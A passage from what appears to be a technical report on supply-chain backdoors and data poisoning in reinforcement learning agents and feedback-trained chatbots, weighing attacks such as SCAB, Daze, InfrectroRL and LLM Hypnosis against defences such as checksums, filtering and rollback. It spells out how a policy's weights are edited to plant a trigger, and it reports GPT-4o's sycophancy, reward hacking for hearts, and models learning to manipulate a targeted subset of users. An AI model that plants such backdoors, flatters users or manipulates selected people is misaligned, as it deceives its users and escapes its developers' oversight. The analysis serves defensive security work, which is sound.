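The attacker prepares a policy that loses as fast as possible to any player, along with a small network that infers the agent's last action from changes on the screen. The network was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

The table shows results for agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, with a 3 per cent chance of starting a trigger. The networks without memory see only the ten most recent frames. The last three columns give the agent's return when the opponent spends 0, 10 or 30 per cent of its steps on the trigger.

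| Game and network | Trigger success | Return, no triggers | Return, 10% triggers | Return, 30% triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, no memory | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong, memory | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, no memory | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, memory | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround, no memory | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround, memory | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

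The paper's abstract reports a peak success rate above 90 per cent and an 80 per cent fall in return. Only one of the twelve combinations of game, algorithm and network passed 90 per cent, and six stayed below 50 per cent. In the Boxing case behind the abstract's figures, the return fell by 84 per cent when the opponent spent 30 per cent of the match on the trigger, but by only 18 per cent when triggers took up 10 per cent of the steps. Memory probably helps the attack because the agent has to connect its response with rewards that arrive later.

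The abstract also calls the 3 per cent "data corruption", which may understate the attack. In the printed procedure, 3 per cent is the chance that the opponent starts a trigger at each normal step. Since a trigger lasts four steps, up to about a tenth of the opponent's moves would belong to triggers, not counting the moves it makes to lose.

Liu and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that a developer who watches the usual training statistics would notice nothing. With a 1 per cent chance of triggers, average rewards barely changed in any of the three games, but episodes in Surround lasted 48 per cent longer than in clean training. In Pong without memory, raising the chance from zero to 3 per cent lowered the agent's normal return from 18.9 to 15.3. A developer who had trained a clean agent on the same task might well notice such differences.

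In a preliminary test, SCAB also worked when the supplied agent was a partner of the agent in training. The partner played badly whenever the other agent failed to show the planted behaviour. In a four-player version of Pong, a hostile teammate achieved a success rate of about 42 per cent. The closest equivalent at the junction would be a supplied controller for the next set of lights, which could send traffic in awkward bursts until the city's controller learned the response the supplier wanted.

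### Tampered training code and edited policies

A supplier can also tamper with the training library or a finished policy. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes an attack of each type and tests both on six Atari games.

The library attack, TrojanentRL, hides in the rollout buffer, the part of the code that holds recent experience until the next update. Developers rarely inspect or change this part because small alterations can spoil training. The tampered buffer checks for a white pixel in the corner of the image and adjusts observations and rewards when it finds one. Discarding the policy and training a new one with the same library therefore plants the backdoor again. The trigger produced the target action at least 96 per cent of the time in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but less than a third of the time in the other three games.

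The InfrectroRL attack needs no training. The attacker downloads a policy, changes some of its parameters and uploads it again, perhaps under a similar name. In the first layer, the attacker cuts one unit's connections to everything except the trigger's pixels. Suppose the trigger is two white pixels, each with a value of 1. The unit multiplies each value by 10, adds the results and subtracts 19.5, and outputs zero if the answer is negative. Two white pixels give 0.5, while pixels of 1 and 0.9 give −0.5, so the unit responds only to a nearly exact match. Later layers amplify this signal until it determines the policy's action.

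The trigger worked at least 99 per cent of the time in all six games, and normal performance stayed between 85 and 100 per cent of a clean policy's. In Pong, two methods for repairing backdoored agents restored the scores of agents backdoored with TrojDRL to near the maximum of 21, but left the edited policy at about −20.

*Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes both attacks, adds another that flips bits in memory while the policy is running. The file on disk would still be genuine, so checking it would reveal nothing wrong. All the thesis's experiments use Atari games or MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds.

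### Who would have to adopt the component

The Daze and SCAB papers both present their attacks as more realistic than earlier ones, which assumed access to the operator's training process. The table compares what each attacker can do during training.

| Attack | Where the attacker gets in | Agent's rewards | Agent's observations | Agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | The training loop | Changes them | Changes them | Changes them in one version |
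| SleeperNets | Stored experience | Reads and changes them | Changes them | Leaves them alone |
| Q-Incept | Stored experience | Reads and changes them | Changes them | Changes the records |
| Daze | A simulator | No access | Changes them | Overrides some |
| SCAB | An opponent or partner | No access | No direct access | Infers them by watching |

Daze has no access to the rewards but controls everything else the agent experiences. SCAB needs the least access of the five attacks. Both attacks work only if the operator chooses the compromised component, and neither paper estimates how likely that is.

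Rathbun and colleagues imagine a developer who builds an accurate simulator and releases it with the attack inside. People would have to choose it over established simulators and use it for a whole training run, which took 2 million steps for the robots and between 10 and 40 million for the Atari agents. They don't test shorter exposure. The attacker would then have to show the trigger to the trained agent. An attacker could save years of work by taking over the releases of a trusted simulator, but would have to hide the change for as long as operators trained on it.

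This threat is most relevant to robotics, where developers routinely train in outside simulators. It is a poor fit for the two well-documented deployments at Alibaba, the stock agent and the recommender, because both learn from the company's own records and the published accounts mention no outside simulator.

SCAB threatens fewer systems because it requires an agent to train against an opponent from an outside source. A stock-ordering agent has no opponent, and game-playing agents often train against copies of themselves. Liu and colleagues cite 2.6 billion downloads of pretrained models from the public repository Hugging Face as evidence of exposure, but that figure covers models of every kind, few of which could serve as an opponent.

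The opponent must also face the agent often enough for the agent to learn the habit. Liu and colleagues report that agents remained vulnerable after training against a mixture of opponents, but an operator who used a supplied opponent for only a few test matches would face much less risk. Policy editing requires far less of the operator, who only has to download the edited policy once and deploy it. In that respect it is the most realistic of these attacks, although the attacker still needs a way to show the agent the trigger.

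### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

No real supply-chain attack is known to have altered a reinforcement learning policy. The documented attacks run malicious code on a developer's computer, usually to steal passwords and keys.

Public model repositories have hosted malicious files for several years. According to Smith and Ingram, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. The models were stored in pickle, a common Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. In early 2025, other researchers were still finding malicious models there that exploited the same weakness.

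In 2026, attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to AI services. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) explains that in the first attack, a group called TeamPCP exploited Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build process then installed. The attackers' code got into two official versions of LiteLLM. These stayed on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, for only 40 minutes, but they exposed cloud keys and credentials for publishing software. The security company CloudSEK estimates that the attack reached 2,500 organisations, but it reconstructed that number from indirect evidence and says the number needs independent verification.

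The second attack came in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) summarises the project's own investigation. In May, LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing a master key. The company removed the file but didn't cancel the key, and an attacker later used it to gain control of all the project's code. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, and within four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

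The first attack also reached Mercor, which hires people to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands" affected, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. The extortion group Lapsus$ claims to have taken up to four terabytes of data, but Mercor hasn't confirmed this. The data may include clients' datasets. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, and suggests that AI developers worry most about rivals learning how they train their models.

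None of these reports describes changed labels or a changed policy, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because few operators look for a backdoor. The stolen keys could also be used for tampering. Someone with an operator's cloud credentials might be able to edit a dataset or replace a policy file, and someone with publishing credentials could change a library that thousands of people use for training.

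### Checking what suppliers deliver

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures would expose a policy that an attacker had edited and passed off as the original, but not a dishonest supplier, who would sign the tampered simulator like any other release. They also fail when an attacker takes over the release process. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers in the October attack used stolen access tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Users then downloaded the packages from the official channels, and a signature added by the same release process would have looked valid.

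An operator can use a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to ensure that it installs the exact version it has already examined. This would also have stopped an attack in late 2022, when someone published a malicious package under the name torchtriton, which was also the name of a component that test versions of the PyTorch library required. The installation program installed the malicious package instead of the real one. For new versions, an operator who waited until a release was more than a week old would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, though waiting also delays urgent security fixes.

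Provenance records list the components and versions used to build a policy and the people who worked on it. They don't reveal backdoors, and an accurate record would list SCAB's opponent or Daze's simulator with no sign of a problem. They become useful once someone else discovers the problem. If the simulator company announced that it had shipped a tampered version for two weeks in March, the junction's operator could immediately check whether the current controller was trained on it. Without a record, the operator would have to suspect every policy trained since then.

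Safe file formats hold only a network's parameters, so opening a file can't run hidden code. They would stop the malicious pickle files. They would also obstruct SCAB in its present form, because the opponent has to add up its rewards and switch between behaviours, which Liu and colleagues say goes slightly beyond what an ordinary network can do. They don't stop InfrectroRL, which changes only the parameters. Old formats can also remain a weakness. Smith and Ingram describe how Keras, a popular machine-learning library, added a safe mode but still loaded older model files unsafely.

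The most promising check against Daze is a second simulator from an unrelated supplier. The operator would start both simulators in the same state, give them the same action and compare the results. Just running the trained policy in the second simulator would reveal little, since the trigger wouldn't appear. Daze altered about half a per cent of the training steps in the Atari games, so a random sample of 1,000 steps would include at least one altered step 99 per cent of the time. That step would be hard to recognise, because the results of two uncompromised simulators also differ, and deliberate random disturbances make them differ more. Nobody has published a test of this method against Daze, and a careful attacker might make the simulator behave normally whenever it seemed to be under inspection.

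If the code is open, the operator can also read it. Rathbun and colleagues recommend this as an immediate precaution but warn that it isn't infallible. A finished policy has less to read. Vyas proposes monitoring the network's internal activity while the agent runs, since a trigger that looks ordinary from outside may still produce an unusual pattern there. In MiniGrid, the best of nine simple detectors had a 98 per cent chance of ranking a triggered observation as more suspicious than a normal one. The junction controller might see the trigger only once in a month of decisions, so even a detector this good could raise many false alarms for each real one.

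An operator can remove a backdoor without finding it by discarding the suspect policy and training a new one from trusted parts, using a different simulator, opponent or library. Continuing to train the old policy takes less compute but is much less reliable. When Liu and colleagues trained a Surround agent for 128,000 further steps against normal players, the trigger's success rate fell only from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent.

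Retraining from scratch helps only if the operator replaces the compromised component. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* claims that its tampered buffer defeats every defence based on retraining, but this is true only if the defender keeps using the same library. An operator who suspected the simulator company and kept the library would retrain the policy and get the same backdoor. At the junction, where the library runs every night, the backdoor would return after each retraining until someone replaced the code.

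## Attacks on an agent that keeps learning in service

The junction controller retrains each night on records of its own decisions. Anything that changes the day's records can therefore change the next day's controller, so an attacker may not need the operator's files or a bribed supplier to change its policy. The attacker can then see what the controller has learned and adjust the next attempt. The new policy also makes different decisions, which determine the records the operator will have the following night.

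### Which attacks need the loop

An attack is specific to agents that learn from their own operational logs only if each of two changes, made alone, would eliminate it. In the first, the operator stops updating the policy. In the second, the operator keeps updating it, but with data that don't come from the agent's own actions, such as the log of a conventional controller at a similar junction.

Spoofing that turns the lights green once isn't specific to agents that keep learning in service, because the same false message would also work on a frozen policy. Editing a fixed dataset isn't specific to them either, because false rewards in a stored file mislead a learner no matter who made the recorded decisions. An attacker can also add false records to any dataset, but if the agent keeps learning in service, how many records the attacker needs and how long the damage lasts may depend on the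 agent's own later choices.

### Rewards that follow the learner's progress

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who sits between the environment and the agent. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of action values and updates one entry after each step. The attacker sees the whole table and the true reward, then adds a number between −Δ and Δ to that reward. The attacker wants the agent to prefer certain actions in a few target states for as many steps as possible.

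Adding Δ to every reward raises the action values by Δ/(1−γ) in the long run, and subtracting it lowers them by the same amount. No sequence of changes can do more, so the attacker can shift the gap between two actions by at most 2Δ/(1−γ). A simple attack, which fixes one false reward for each state and action, can always shift it by 2Δ/(1+γ). Let $g$ be the largest gap, over the target states, between the agent's best action and the best action that the attacker would accept. The two limits are then

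$$\Delta_{\text{safe}}=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,g\qquad\qquad\Delta_{\text{feasible}}=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,g$$

Below the safe limit, the attacker can't hold the target policy in the long run. Above the feasible limit, the attacker can force it on all but a finite number of steps. Below a separate limit, the agent is guaranteed to end up with its original best policy in every state. That limit's formula replaces $g$ with the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state.

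In an earlier example, switching the lights was worth −46 and holding them −55. If the attacker wants the controller to hold in that state and doesn't care about any other state, $g$ is 9. With γ at 0.9, changes below 0.45 per reward are too small for the attack to succeed, and changes above 8.55 are large enough. Between those limits, the theory neither guarantees nor rules out success. Zhang and colleagues found successful attacks at 0.1 on a test problem where the limits were 0.0069 and 0.132.

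The safety guarantee assumes the agent's learning rate shrinks over time, so each new record counts for less. The agents in the paper's experiments use a constant rate of 0.9, which the guarantee doesn't cover. An operator might also keep the rate constant so the controller can adapt to new traffic. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with wide gaps between good and bad actions, which raises both limits. Multiplying every reward by ten wouldn't help at the junction, because the effect of a false waiting time would also grow tenfold.

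An attack that fixes the false rewards in advance can be slow, because the attacker has to wait for the agent to reach the target state. Suppose that state is at the far end of a corridor and the agent's policy leads away from it. If the agent explores on a tenth of its steps, choosing between the two directions at random, it moves towards the target with a probability of 0.05 on each step. The chance of three such moves in a row is one in 8,000, and the chance of five is one in 3.2 million.

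An adaptive attacker reads the table and chooses each false reward so that the agent comes to prefer moving towards the target, which it then does with a probability of 0.95. Once the agent arrives, the attacker makes the desired action look best and starts on the next target state. The attack takes the most distant state first and preserves what it has already achieved. If Δ is large enough, the expected number of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy is at most

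$$\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\left[\,kH|S|+D_\varepsilon\left(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of target states, $|S|$ the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions, $H$ the maximum episode length and $\varepsilon$ the exploration rate. $D_\varepsilon$ is the largest expected number of steps between any two states for an agent trying to reach the second from the first. In grid worlds it grows no faster than the square of the number of states, so the bound is polynomial in $|S|$ if $k$ is small. But with two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the second term in the brackets by 20. The result suits someone like the haulage firm, which cares about only a few traffic states.

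The exponential figure for the fixed attack is an upper bound, so it does not prove that every fixed attack must be slow. Experiments support the figure, however. On chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of steps needed rose roughly exponentially for the best fixed attack and linearly for the adaptive attacks. On a five-state chain, a fixed attack limited to reward changes of 0.2 needed about 9,430 steps, while an adaptive one limited to changes of 1 needed about 30. Because the limits differ, this comparison overstates the value of adapting. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. A change of 1 is as large as the reward for reaching the goal, so a check on the range of rewards might well catch it.

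An attacker can steer the agent in this way only if it keeps learning from its own logs. The attack changes where the agent goes and so what it experiences next. At the junction, even an attacker with full access could respond to a new policy only once a day, when it appears.

### Attacking an unknown learner

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes U2, an attack that requires no prior knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. The attacker can watch states, actions and rewards, and can replace every reward. U2 targets a series of agents that learn the same task one after another, as when a company trains a new controller for each of several hundred similar junctions.

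For the first few agents, U2 replaces each reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. All actions then earn the same on average, so an efficient learner should keep trying all of them. While it explores, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions. For the remaining agents, U2 leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged and lowers the others enough to make the target policy the best one in every environment consistent with the records.

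The attacker's cost is the size of the changes plus a penalty for each step on which an agent departs from the target policy. After the exploration phase, U2 incurs this cost only on those steps. An algorithm that learns efficiently soon stops choosing actions that seem to earn less, so the attack's cost is lower against a better learner. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the average cost per step approaches zero as the number of agents and their training length grow. They also show that U2's cost can come close to that of the best known white-box attack, although a closer match requires more agents in the exploration phase.

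This black-box attacker still has a great deal of power. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to mislead a shopping platform, but such a seller couldn't replace every customer's feedback. An operator would probably also notice the coin flips, because they would make waiting times unrelated to the traffic. The exploration phase is specific to agents that keep learning in service, because it exploits the agent's own choice of actions, while the later penalties would also work in a fixed dataset.

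### Fake feedback on one-step decisions

A bandit is a learner whose choices don't affect what happens next, so it only has to find the option with the highest average reward. Recommenders often use bandits, and outsiders can easily send them feedback. In earlier attacks on bandits, such as one by Jun and colleagues in 2018, the attacker could see each choice and change its reward before the learner received it. The total change to the rewards grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but the attacker had to control the feedback channel throughout.

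*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can act only through fake accounts. The attacker can't edit or delete genuine feedback, and each fake reward must fall within the normal range, such as one to five stars. But unlike the 2018 attacker, this one can submit feedback on any option at any time, whatever the learner has just chosen.

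Their main target is an algorithm called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In round $t$, it chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average recorded reward of option $i$, $N_i$ the number of records for it and $\sigma$ a measure of how much rewards vary. The second term is a bonus for options with few records, and it grows slowly while an option goes untried.

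The attacker waits until the learner has tried each rival of the promoted option a few hundred times, then adds enough minimum ratings to push the rival's average well below the promoted option's. If the margin, after an allowance for uncertainty, is $3\sigma\delta_0$, the learner won't try the rival again until the rival's bonus exceeds that margin. This happens when $\log t$ reaches $N_i\delta_0^2$, where $N_i$ is the rival's number of records, or around round $e^{N_i\delta_0^2}$. With $\delta_0$ at 0.2, the learner won't retry a rival with 200 records until about round 3,000, or one with 300 until about round 163,000.

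The number of fake records needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Extending the attack from a million rounds to a trillion roughly doubles the number. In a fixed dataset, by contrast, the number of false rows needed grows in proportion to the data. The attack on the learning loop needs fewer because the learner stops collecting records of the rival, so the attacker has to outweigh only the few hundred the learner already has.

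In one experiment, the learner chose among ten films with simulated reactions based on real ratings, and the attacker promoted the least popular film. After a million rounds, the learner had chosen that film 99.68 per cent of the time. An attacker limited to ten fake records at a time, with pauses between batches, did equally well. When the same number of fakes arrived at random times, the learner chose the film only 0.02 per cent of the time, so the attack depended on timing. To time the fakes well, the attacker has to know how often the learner has tried each option and with what results, but a website that displays rating counts and averages reveals much of this.

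The theorem covers less than the experiment might suggest, because it requires the lowest possible reward to be far below the promoted option's average. With the experiment's settings, the gap would have to be about 5.7, which is impossible for rewards between 0 and 1. Zeng and colleagues say a weaker condition is enough in practice if it holds at the moment of the attack. The learner in their study also accepts every record without filtering. They leave open whether the method extends to bandits that account for each user's circumstances, or to full reinforcement learning.

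### Why an avoided action stays avoided

How long the effects of poisoning last after the attack ends depends on how the agent explores. In the earlier example, action A succeeded in 70 of 100 records and action B in 50 of 100. Suppose the agent keeps learning, B's average stays at 0.5, and the agent tries whichever action looks worse once in 40 rounds.

An attacker adds $k$ false failures for A. Each later try of A succeeds with probability 0.7, so after $n$ tries the agent will on average prefer A again when

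$$\frac{70+0.7n}{100+k+n}>0.5\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n>2.5\,(k-40)$$

| False failures of A | A's average after the attack | Honest tries needed | Rounds, trying A once in 40 | Rounds, trying A every other time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.496 | 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.350 | 150 | 6,000 | 300 |
| 200 | 0.233 | 400 | 16,000 | 800 |

Five times as many false records make the damage last more than a hundred times as long. At one decision every ten seconds, 120 rounds take 20 minutes and 16,000 rounds take about 44 hours if this traffic state comes up every time, and longer if it doesn't. Over the 16,000 rounds, the agent chooses B about 15,600 times and loses about 3,120 successes, or nearly 16 for each false record.

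The last column shows the effect of the loop. If someone else chose the actions and tried A half the time, the same 400 honest records would arrive 20 times sooner. The agent's wrong estimate leads it to avoid A, but only trying A produces the evidence that would correct the estimate. An agent that never explored would never recover, even from 41 false records.

The agent quickly corrects errors in the other direction. Suppose the attacker instead adds 200 false successes for B, which raises its average to 0.83. The agent now chooses B in 39 of every 40 rounds, but B succeeds only half the time, so its average falls back below A's 0.7 after about 205 rounds. This helps explain why Zeng and colleagues' attacker gives bad ratings to rival films instead of good ratings to the promoted one.

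### False observations that become training data

An attacker can cause the same kinds of error by spoofing a message, without access to the log. Suppose the simplified junction has eight cars on the north road and five on the east, and the attacker adds four phantoms to the east queue. The controller receives a report of eight and nine, and turns the east lights green. Two real cars join each queue and six leave the east road. If the phantoms vanish at the same time, the next report shows ten cars north and one east.

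According to the log, a single green light cleared ten cars, although it can clear only six. If the reward is minus the number of cars still waiting, this record has a reward of −11, while an honest record starting from queues of eight and nine cars would have had a reward of −15 whichever road got the green. After enough such false records, the controller will favour the east road in similar traffic, even when nobody is sending false messages.

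The haulage firm's advantage would fade, because the controller would often give the east road a green and the accurate results would correct its estimate. Someone who wanted to deprive a competitor's road of green lights could do more lasting damage by adding phantom vehicles after each green, so that the green seemed to clear no traffic. The controller would then avoid giving that road a green, and so would rarely get the chance to learn that a green there worked.

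This attack is specific to an agent that learns in service because the same message causes a decision and corrupts the record of its result. Neither effect alone is specific to such an agent, since a frozen policy would also give the immediate green, and false reports in another controller's log could also mislead a learner.

An attacker can also change the agent's data so gradually that the altered data comes to be treated as normal. Suppose a program raises an alarm when the average reported queue is more than 5 per cent longer than the day before. An attacker who adds 4 per cent a day doubles the reported queue in 18 days without an alarm. Comparing each day with a fixed month from before the controller went into service would catch this on the second day, but would also raise an alarm when a new housing estate brought real traffic. Slow drift works only on a system that keeps updating,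 but it would work equally well on one that doesn't learn from its own decisions.

### Real behaviour that teaches the wrong lesson

An attacker who controls another participant can influence learning without falsifying any records. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that learns the best response to a partner while an attacker changes the partner's behaviour. The attacker uses the partner to change what the agent learns, unlike adversarial opponents that beat a fixed policy. The partner can be someone the agent meets in service, rather than a hostile opponent that a developer downloads.

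In the simplest example, the partner plays *a* or *b*, and the agent can play *a*, play *b* or do nothing. The agent earns 1 for matching the partner, a smaller amount $r$ for doing nothing and 0 for a mismatch. The partner normally plays *a*, so the agent learns to play *a* too. The attacker wants the agent to do nothing. If the partner plays *a* with probability $p$, the agent's better guess earns $\max(p,1-p)$, which is at least 0.5. The attack can therefore succeed only if $r$ is above 0.5 and the partner mixes its moves. If the attacker could change rewards directly, raising $r$ above 1 would always work.

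A similar attack at the junction might use convoys of real lorries. If the convoys always came from the north, the controller would learn to prepare a long green light for that road. If they came from either road at random, it might learn to divide the time equally, provided that this worked better than guessing the road and being right half the time.

The attacker may also find that no behaviour produces the desired policy. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such behaviour exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They rate an attack as better the less the partner departs from its usual behaviour. The attack isn't specific to learning in service, because they point out that the attacker could behave the same way while someone collected data for offline training.

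### Products trained on their users' feedback

Chatbot developers have begun to train on the reactions of ordinary users, which gives anyone with an account a small influence over the next version. The best-documented failure happened without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

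OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer, so their ratings probably amplified the problem. Live tests with a small share of users went well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The case shows that ordinary user votes can help change a model used by millions, but not that a small group could choose the direction of the change.

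Meta's published method gives a better idea of how much influence one user might have. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies did, so they increased the share to 10 per cent in the training data. Someone who marked every reply with a heart would supply as many positive examples as a thousand typical users who each sent the same number of messages. Nobody has tested such an attack on this system, and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety would limit its effect.

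In live tests, the model with the greatest weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them. Some models also learned in training to solicit hearts with farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This reward hacking was not an attack, but it shows that the system can learn a narrow habit from a rare signal.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a user could plant a false claim in a model. The model writes every response it is trained on, so the user asks it to flip a coin and state either the truth or the false claim, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false claim comes up. The coin flip matters because training can't reinforce a response that never appears and has little effect on one that is already certain. Including the question whose answer the user wants to change, such as "What is a wag?" for an invented animal, helps the false claim carry over to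 other conversations.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the retraining on a model with seven billion parameters, using 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. To find an upper limit, they first assumed an attacker who could put the false examples directly into the training data. The model then chose the planted claim in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and produced it in 93 per cent of open ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. They report that votes alone could also plant false facts, fake financial news and insecure programming habits.

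One in ten votes is a very high share for a popular service. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but their main experiments keep the share at 10 per cent, so the results provide little evidence about whether millions of honest users would dilute the attack. Their attack does pass the test for specificity. It would disappear if retraining stopped, and also if paid writers supplied the responses, because the attacker's prompts would then produce no training examples.

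A coding assistant that retrained on the suggestions its users accepted would face a similar risk, because a user could ask for insecure code and accept it. Programmers may also accept a suggestion and correct it later, which makes acceptance an ambiguous signal. Hillel and colleagues' result on insecure code makes the threat plausible, but it comes from simulated retraining on a chatbot rather than from a coding product.

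A small group of users can also train a model to misbehave only with them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model on ratings from simulated users. When only 2 per cent of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from clues in the conversation and behaved well with everyone else. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that nobody planted. An attacker might be able to plant one by rewarding bad behaviour only in conversations that contain a chosen phrase, but the experiments didn't cover this.

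### Filtering, robust estimates, exploration and rollback

Filtering removes suspicious records before the agent learns from them. It works best when the filter has information that the attacker can't influence, such as a camera's count of the cars. A filter that learns what is normal from the same log as the agent can protect an attack, because once A's recorded average has fallen to 0.23, a run of genuine successes looks suspicious.

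Filtering user feedback has had mixed results. Meta tried to remove examples in which users had penalised the chatbot for properly refusing a request, but saw only marginal gains and kept most of its data unfiltered. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove problematic conversations, harmful behaviour decreased in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

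*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how filtering errors can build up over repeated rounds of training. Small language models attempted shopping tasks for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that a filter had accepted as successful. One filter counted polite thanks as success, and three of five models collapsed after the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, models whose accepted attempts included more failures ended up performing worse (rank correlation −0.81). These filtering errors were accidental, but an attacker who could get failures past the filter might cause similar damage.

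A stricter filter kept four of five models close to the best achievable result for two weeks. By day 60 they had declined to the level of models that judged their own work, because the filter accepted too few examples, although those it accepted were still clean. An operator who responds to an attack by rejecting more data could therefore harm the agent by leaving it too little to learn from.

Robust estimators limit the influence of extreme values, but a false failure looks the same as a real one. With 41 false failures, A has 70 successes and 71 failures. Discarding the top and bottom tenth of the records leaves its average at 0.496, and its median changes from success to failure. Limiting how much each account or vehicle can contribute is more useful, because the attacker then needs many identities. Some bandit algorithms are designed to withstand corrupted rewards, but Zeng and colleagues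 note that the guarantees for these algorithms usually assume an attacker who can't see the learner's choice before changing the feedback.

Forced exploration shortens the time that false failures affect the agent's choices. If the agent tried A once in 4 rounds instead of once in 40, it would recover from 200 false failures in 1,600 rounds instead of 16,000. In normal times, however, it would lose 0.05 successes per round by trying the worse action that often, compared with 0.005 at the lower rate.

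An attacker who stays can keep A suppressed indefinitely by adding more false records. Relative to the 0.5 that A has to beat, each honest try gains 0.2 on average and each false failure loses 0.5. If the agent tries A once every 40 rounds, the attacker needs only one false record every 100 rounds. If it tries A every 4 rounds, the attacker needs one every 10. With steady exploration, the number of false records needed therefore grows in proportion to time, whereas the attacks on UCB that need little tampering rely on the learner trying the rivals less and less often. Zeng and colleagues point out that a steady supply of honest feedback from elsewhere would have a similar effect.

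Rollback replaces the current policy with an earlier one. OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o three days after completing the release, and the process took around 24 hours. In the meantime, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The junction's operator could restore the previous day's policy much faster, but if the false records stayed in the log, the next training run would bring the problem back.

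Even if the operator can't identify the false records, rolling back to an older policy can help outweigh them. An older policy that prefers A will try it in 39 of every 40 rounds. If the operator keeps that policy fixed, it will take about 410 rounds to collect the 400 honest records needed to outweigh 200 false ones. The operator still has to pick a version from before the attack, which is difficult if the attacker added a few false records each day. A policy trained before outsiders could affect the log would be safer, but after a year of changing traffic it might perform worse than the poisoned one.

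## Tampering with the logs and with the tests that approve a new policy

Each night the junction's operator must decide whether the newly trained controller is better than the one in service. Trying every candidate on real traffic would be slow, and a bad one would cause jams. In medicine, a trial of an untested policy might be unethical. Operators therefore estimate a candidate's value from the log of the policy in service. An attacker who distorts that estimate can get a bad policy approved or a good one rejected.

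### Estimating one policy from another's log

The log shows only what happened after the actions that the old policy chose. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by giving more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often. For one-step decisions, the estimated value of a new policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the observation in row $i$, $a_i$ the logged action, $r_i$ the reward and $p_i$ the propensity. The fraction is the row's weight, so if the new policy would choose an action twice as often as the old one did, each record of that action counts double. The estimate is correct on average if the propensities are right and the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

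*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that uses this formula to compare policies for choosing news stories on the MSN home page. The paper cites a calculation that the data needed for 21 live trials could evaluate a billion policies. This efficiency also helps an attacker, because one false record can affect the estimate for every policy that would have chosen the logged action.

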